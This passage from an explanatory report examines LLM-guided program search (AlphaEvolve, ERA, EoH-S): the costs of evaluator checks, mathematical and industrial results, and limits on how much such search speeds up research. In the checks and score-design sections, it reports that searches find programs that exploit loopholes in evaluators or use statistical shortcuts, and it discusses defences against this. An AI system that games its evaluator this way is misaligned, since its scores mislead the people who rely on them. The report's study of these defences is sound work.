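| Vehicle routing, largest standard set | 27.0 | 23.7 | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| Bin packing, one of the Scholl sets | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 14.1 |

The routing excesses are large because these heuristics build a route one stop at a time, without local search. Taking the ten best heuristics from an ordinary search helped much less than evolving a set of heuristics, probably because the ten best tend to be similar. However, EoH-S gained almost nothing on four of the five standard bin packing sets.

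The user has to run all ten heuristics on each instance and keep the best result. This takes little compute for a travelling salesman problem, but it is impossible in online bin packing, where each item must be placed before the next one arrives. The user would have to pick one rule in advance, whereas the 0.14% depends on choosing the best rule after all the items have been packed. EoH-S also learns only from its training instances, so a set of heuristics can be too narrow, just as a single rule can.

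### What the checks cost

Most of these checks cost little compared with the search itself.

| Check | Extra evaluations | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check inside the evaluator | None | Known loopholes |
| Re-running programs that would take the lead | About 6 for each run of 200 proposals | Loopholes discovered after the search |
| Evaluation in stages, in the scaffold example | 100 passes on top of 150 | Lucky scores |
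| Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions | 128 for a loop with 1,280 | Overstated gains |

The IBM researchers limited the number of re-runs by going through each run in order and re-running a program only if its score would beat the best valid score so far. If the log had stored how much of the task each program completed, they would not have needed any re-runs.

Hu and Tang's audit on unused questions removed the average bias in the loop's reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still as large as many real gains, and measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions. The audit questions also have to stay out of the search, because the audit becomes another selection set if a researcher keeps changing the search until the audit score looks good.

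A broad test at the end is also practical. EoH's bin packing search scored up to 2,000 heuristics on five sequences each, or up to 10,000 packings, so testing its final rule on all 6,064 instances of *Beyond the Hype* takes fewer packings than the search. Collecting instances that resemble the intended use is harder.

Repeated scoring is the only check whose cost depends heavily on the task. At the invented prices from the first section, scoring every program ten times instead of once would add about 10% to the cost of a search with 20-second evaluations. For agent scaffolds, where evaluation is almost the whole cost, it would make the search nearly ten times as expensive, so staged evaluation is most useful for them.

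Exact verification is the strongest check where it applies. The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle test the finished object, so it doesn't matter how a program found it. None of the 240 best programs in the IBM audit was an exploit. The tolerance still has to be strict, because the circles in the ShinkaEvolve packing had to be made slightly smaller to fit.

A heuristic has to work on untested inputs, so checking its past outputs is not enough. Formal verification can help with part of this. A person or a model writes a proof that the code has some property on every allowed input, and a proof checker confirms each step. For a bin packing rule, the property could be that every item goes into a bin and no bin overflows. Writing the proof takes extra work but no additional evaluations. The proof covers only the stated property, so the three-transaction schedule would have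 passed if the specification had not required every transaction. The proof also cannot show that a rule packs typical items well, which still requires tests on new instances.

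## What does this mean for the pace of AI-assisted research?

Program searches have produced new mathematical constructions, and companies and scientists already use some of the code these searches have found. It is far less clear how much the searches speed up research as a whole, because writing candidate programs is only one part of a project.

### Mathematical results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that needs seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. Novikov and colleagues report that in the 56 years since, nobody had beaten 49 in ordinary arithmetic. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had reached 47, but only in arithmetic modulo 2.

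Saving one multiplication matters because the method also works on large matrices. A program can cut a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and use the same method again for every product of two blocks. The number of multiplications for n × n matrices then grows as n^ω, with

ω = log 48 / log 4 ≈ 2.792

compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. At n = 4,096, which is 4⁶, the new method needs 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12% fewer. These counts leave out additions, which also take time.

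AlphaEvolve's original method for multiplying 4x4 matrices used complex numbers. It was of little use for matrices of real numbers, because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Within weeks, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic converted it into a method that uses only rational numbers and still needs 48 multiplications.

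AlphaEvolve improved the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 problems in other areas of mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it on about 20%. Most of the improvements they illustrate are small, ranging from about 0.0005% to 1.5%.

The later study by Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and had similar results. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It sometimes also turned results for a few input values into a formula for all values. The researchers could then pass a construction to Deep Think, a reasoning model, for a proof, and to AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check.

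### Google's own uses

Google DeepMind published lists of practical uses in May 2025 and May 2026. The gains in the table are the company's own figures.

| Use | Reported gain | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | 2025 |
| A matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | 2025 |
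| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Unnecessary bits removed | 2025 |
| Policies for what a processor keeps in its cache | Two days of work instead of months | 2026 |
| The database Spanner | 20% less redundant writing | 2026 |
| Training one of the largest models at the payment company Klarna | Twice as fast | 2026 |
| Route planning at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | 2026 |

The size of a gain depends on how good the old code was and how often it runs. Google's scheduler was already very efficient, so 0.7% is a plausible improvement, and at Google's scale it is worth a great deal. Klarna's doubling of training speed suggests that its starting program had much more room for improvement. FM Logistic's percentage gain is large, but it saves only a little over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the routes total roughly 150,000 kilometres a year,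 about as much as one or two long-distance lorries drive.

Only a few of the claims concern the pace of work. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues wrote that optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. In the 2026 list, Novikov and colleagues say the cache policies took two days to produce, where people had previously needed months. They don't say whether the two days include writing the evaluator, or how many other searches found nothing. These examples of large time savings are believable, but a company choosing its best cases will not give a good estimate of the average.

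### Scientific software

ERA, Google's system for writing scientific software, provides better evidence because *Nature* published its methods and results in 2026 and other groups maintain most of the benchmarks.

One task was to combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories. Each laboratory's equipment leaves its own pattern in the data, which the software has to remove without removing real differences between cells. Aygün and colleagues ran 87 searches, most of which started from a written idea such as a summary of a published method. They scored candidates on one dataset and tested the winners on six others, with 1.7 million cells in total. Forty of the 87 beat every method on the public leaderboard.

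The best of them scored 14% higher than the best published method. It improved mainly by combining two known methods, ComBat and BBKNN. It first corrects the data with ComBat, then uses BBKNN to link each cell to similar cells from other laboratories. The search found the ComBat step on its 429th attempt. Aygün and colleagues confirmed that the step mattered by adding it to the published version of BBKNN, which also improved.

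The source of the ideas affected how often the searches succeeded. Of the 66 searches that mostly started from published methods or pairs of them, 35 beat the leaderboard. Of the 21 that started from ideas proposed by two AI research tools, only five did.

The results on forecasting Covid hospital admissions need more caution. In a retrospective test over the 2024–25 season, ERA's model had an average error of 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Aygün and colleagues also report 14 further models that beat the CDC's forecast, but they compared these over only three weeks, which is too short a period to rank forecasting models reliably. In those same weeks, the ERA model from the season-long test had a higher error than the CDC's forecast, 14.39 against 12.85, according to the paper's supplement.

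Google has since published forecasts for flu, Covid and the respiratory virus RSV. Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, report that these consistently rank at or near the top of the CDC's leaderboards. This is also a company report, but the leaderboards are public. The report also lists eight manuscripts that apply ERA to scientific problems, such as mapping carbon dioxide every ten minutes from weather satellite data.

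Aygün and colleagues tested whether the search was necessary by comparing ERA, at 128 programs per search, with the best of 1,000 independent attempts, using five models on two tasks. ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though two of those leads, and its one loss, were smaller than the usual variation between runs. It lost only with GPT-5 on combining cell data, because the model's first attempts at that task were already very good.

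### The argument for acceleration

The most direct argument for faster research is that proposals have become cheap. Many of the searches described earlier cost less than $20, and even the 6,400-program AlphaEvolve run cost about $5,400. ERA's main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, inexpensive model, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the results only modestly. A researcher can therefore test ideas that would not have been worth a week of programming. Aygün and colleagues estimate that exploring a set of ideas now takes hours or days instead of weeks or months.

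Searches can also run in parallel. If each of the 87 searches on cell data tried 500 programs, at the eight minutes per program that Aygün and colleagues measured, all of them would take about eight months on one chip. On 87 chips, they would take less than three days and use the same number of chip hours. A scientist who implements methods one by one cannot get this speedup.

The third argument is about feedback. AlphaEvolve shortened the training of Gemini, the model that writes AlphaEvolve's programs, and a better or cheaper Gemini can then improve the next search. Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of r per cent, through the additional experiments or better models that it pays for. That gain leads to another, and the total in per cent is

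1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

for r below 1. With r = 0.5, the original 1% eventually becomes 2%. The gains keep growing without further help only if r is at least 1.

Google's figures cover only the first gain, so r can't be calculated from them. If the savings are only used to run more queries of the same kind, r is probably small, since extra samples had almost stopped raising the scores in the IBM study. Most of the feedback would have to come from better models, and those depend on far more than faster kernels.

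The kernel is an example of how a large local gain can have a small overall effect. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if this shortened training by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%.

### The evaluation bottleneck

The same arithmetic applies to a research project. Suppose that evaluation takes up a share e of the project's time and cannot be shortened, while everything else becomes s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

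1 / (e + (1 − e) / s)

This formula is Amdahl's law. In a ten-week project, for example, evaluation might take six weeks (60%), and writing and revising programs the other four.

| Speed of writing programs | Length of the project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 weeks | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 8 weeks | 1.25 |
| Ten times as fast | 6.4 weeks | 1.56 |
| Free and instant | 6 weeks | 1.67 |

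Even if proposals took no time, this project would go at most 1.67 times as fast, and a search ten times as fast as a person already achieves most of that speedup.

This limit assumes that the project needs the same evaluations as before, in the same order. Running evaluations in parallel can raise the limit. Suppose another project spends 60% of its time on evaluation, 20% on formulating the problem and building the evaluator, and 20% on writing programs. If writing programs took no time, the project would go 1.25 times as fast. If ten machines also shared the evaluations, the speedup would rise to 1 / (0.06 + 0.2) ≈ 3.8. Formulation would then take most of the remaining time, so even with unlimited machines the speedup could not exceed 5.

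Steps that depend on each other can't run in parallel. At 192 minutes per program, as in the zebrafish task, a chain of 15 successive improvements would take 48 hours no matter how many chips were available. Running programs in parallel also doesn't reduce the total compute needed to evaluate them.

A search can sometimes reduce the compute that evaluation takes. For the zebrafish data, ERA found prediction models that train in under two hours on one older graphics chip. The best earlier model needed 36 hours on 16 much faster chips, or 576 chip hours. ERA's model was also more accurate, except at predicting one step ahead, and a second search found a better model for that case. Later projects on the same data can run far more experiments for the same money.

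Some evaluations take a fixed amount of time. A live test of flu forecasts takes a whole flu season. A new chip has to be manufactured before anyone can measure it, though software can verify much of the design earlier. Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope because the loop requires an automatic evaluator. This leaves out much of biology and chemistry, except where a reliable simulation exists.

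### Writing the score

Building an automatic evaluator also takes expert work. In one task described in the ERA supplement, ERA had to compute integrals on which a standard numerical program fails. Aygün and colleagues used Gemini to convert formulas from a reference book into code, then checked the results by hand. This manual work, not computing power, limited the dataset to 38 integrals. ERA's program solved 17 of the 19 integrals reserved for testing to within 3%.

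For open questions, people have to invent a score as well as collect the data. One follow-up project looked for an exact formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, hypothetical thin defects in space. The researchers scored each proposed formula by how closely it matched a precise numerical calculation, and the search found six different derivations of the exact answer. This discovery depended on a well-chosen score. Aygün and colleagues say that designing such scores takes iteration, domain expertise and creativity.

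When a problem is poorly formulated, a search can find a solution that scores well but is scientifically wrong. In another follow-up, ERA modelled the activity of a simulated zebrafish brain. Without further guidance, it found models that predicted well by using statistical shortcuts. It recovered the circuit's actual mechanisms only after the researchers supplied the wiring diagram. Choosing that constraint was a scientific decision, much like the reformulations that improved mathematical searches more than the search method did.

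The *Nature* referees raised related objections in the published *Peer Review File*. One pointed out that five of the six tasks were predictive modelling, so they mainly tested engineering, and that users still had to design the scores. Another noted that the manuscript gave no data for its claim that scientific software is slow to develop. Any estimate of acceleration needs such data, because the time saved by writing software faster depends on how much of a project goes into writing it.

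These limits can change. In the integral task, the model already did part of the preparation, and language models will probably write more evaluators. People will still need to check that the score measures what they want, because searches readily find programs that score well by exploiting flaws in the evaluator.

### Algorithms found by proof

Some of the largest recent advances in algorithms came from models that reason their way to a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical papers written by an internal model. Two of them give algorithms for the Fourier transform and for multiplying integers that need fewer than about n log n steps for inputs of size n. The Fourier transform splits a signal into waves, and its standard fast method dates from the 1960s. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that most experts had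 believed n log n was the best possible for multiplication.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives the new Fourier algorithm's running time as about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion items, the smaller exponent saves less than one step in a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson, a computer scientist, doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm soon. The result matters because it breaks the n log n barrier, and the ideas behind it may lead to useful methods later.

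OpenAI's model also went much further than AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication. Theoretical methods with exponents below 2.38 have existed since the late 1980s, but they only save time on impractically large matrices. OpenAI's new method lowers the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI followed this on 24 November with a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. A search loop could not have produced this proof by testing programs, because an evaluator cannot measure a limit on all possible algorithms by running examples.

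OpenAI has published some information about how the model worked:

- In OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company wrote that training had begun on 28 August 2026. By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems.
- OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* accompanies the papers and the machine-checkable proofs, which OpenAI wrote for some of the results in the proof checker Lean.
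- Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

Prompting an agent once is very different from using thousands of queries to improve a population of programs. The single prompt may still have involved a great deal of trial and error, because an agent can try and discard many ideas within one session. The cost of a proof depends on the number of tokens per session and the number of failed sessions, and we can't infer either from the number of prompts. The published details are therefore not enough to compare the cost with that of FunSearch or AlphaEvolve.

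Program search and reasoning models suit different problems. Program search needs scores for partial progress, which an unfinished proof doesn't have. A reasoning model can work without them, and a proof checker then verifies the finished argument. Program search remains useful where there is no theorem to prove, such as finding a packing rule for one company's parcels or a faster kernel for one type of chip. Google DeepMind also combines elements of both. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of agents that improve quantum algorithms for simulating fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

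Even when proofs are easy to check, people need time to understand them. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz could not read one of the papers without help from AI. AI can shorten this step as well, and Harvey used long discussions with Claude Fable 5.1 to understand the multiplication algorithm. By 27 October, Shpilka had written *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), which explains the matrix result to other researchers. Three weeks is fast for a paper this difficult, but the model had produced its 372 papers at more than nine a day.

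### Measurements of research as a whole

Three publications from November 2026 address the pace of AI research more generally.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. This is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence, because METR had access to data that outsiders normally don't see. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate in detail. The estimate also measures progress on well-specified tasks, the kind that a program can score.

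*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If this rate held for all of a researcher's work, and checking the results took no time, the researcher would work 1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.9 times as fast. The real factor could be lower, because researchers probably give agents the tasks that suit them, or higher, because an agent's failed attempt may still save time.

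Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would pay for 120 of the $20 searches in the study by Gideoni and colleagues, so the price of model queries is unlikely to hold such a researcher back.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capability. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Program search is on the verifiable side because it cannot start without a way to score programs. The paper's argument is a judgement about the future, but the ERA projects fit it well. The searches in those projects took days at most, while people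 had to decide what to measure.

None of the three measures the effect of evolutionary search separately. METR's estimate covers every way in which AI helps Anthropic's researchers, and OpenAI's agents do many kinds of work, most of which probably don't involve a population of programs. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare matched projects, some using evolutionary search and some using an ordinary coding agent, and record the hours people spent on the evaluator and on checking the winning program. The studies that compare search methods at equal tokens or equal cost don't count those hours.
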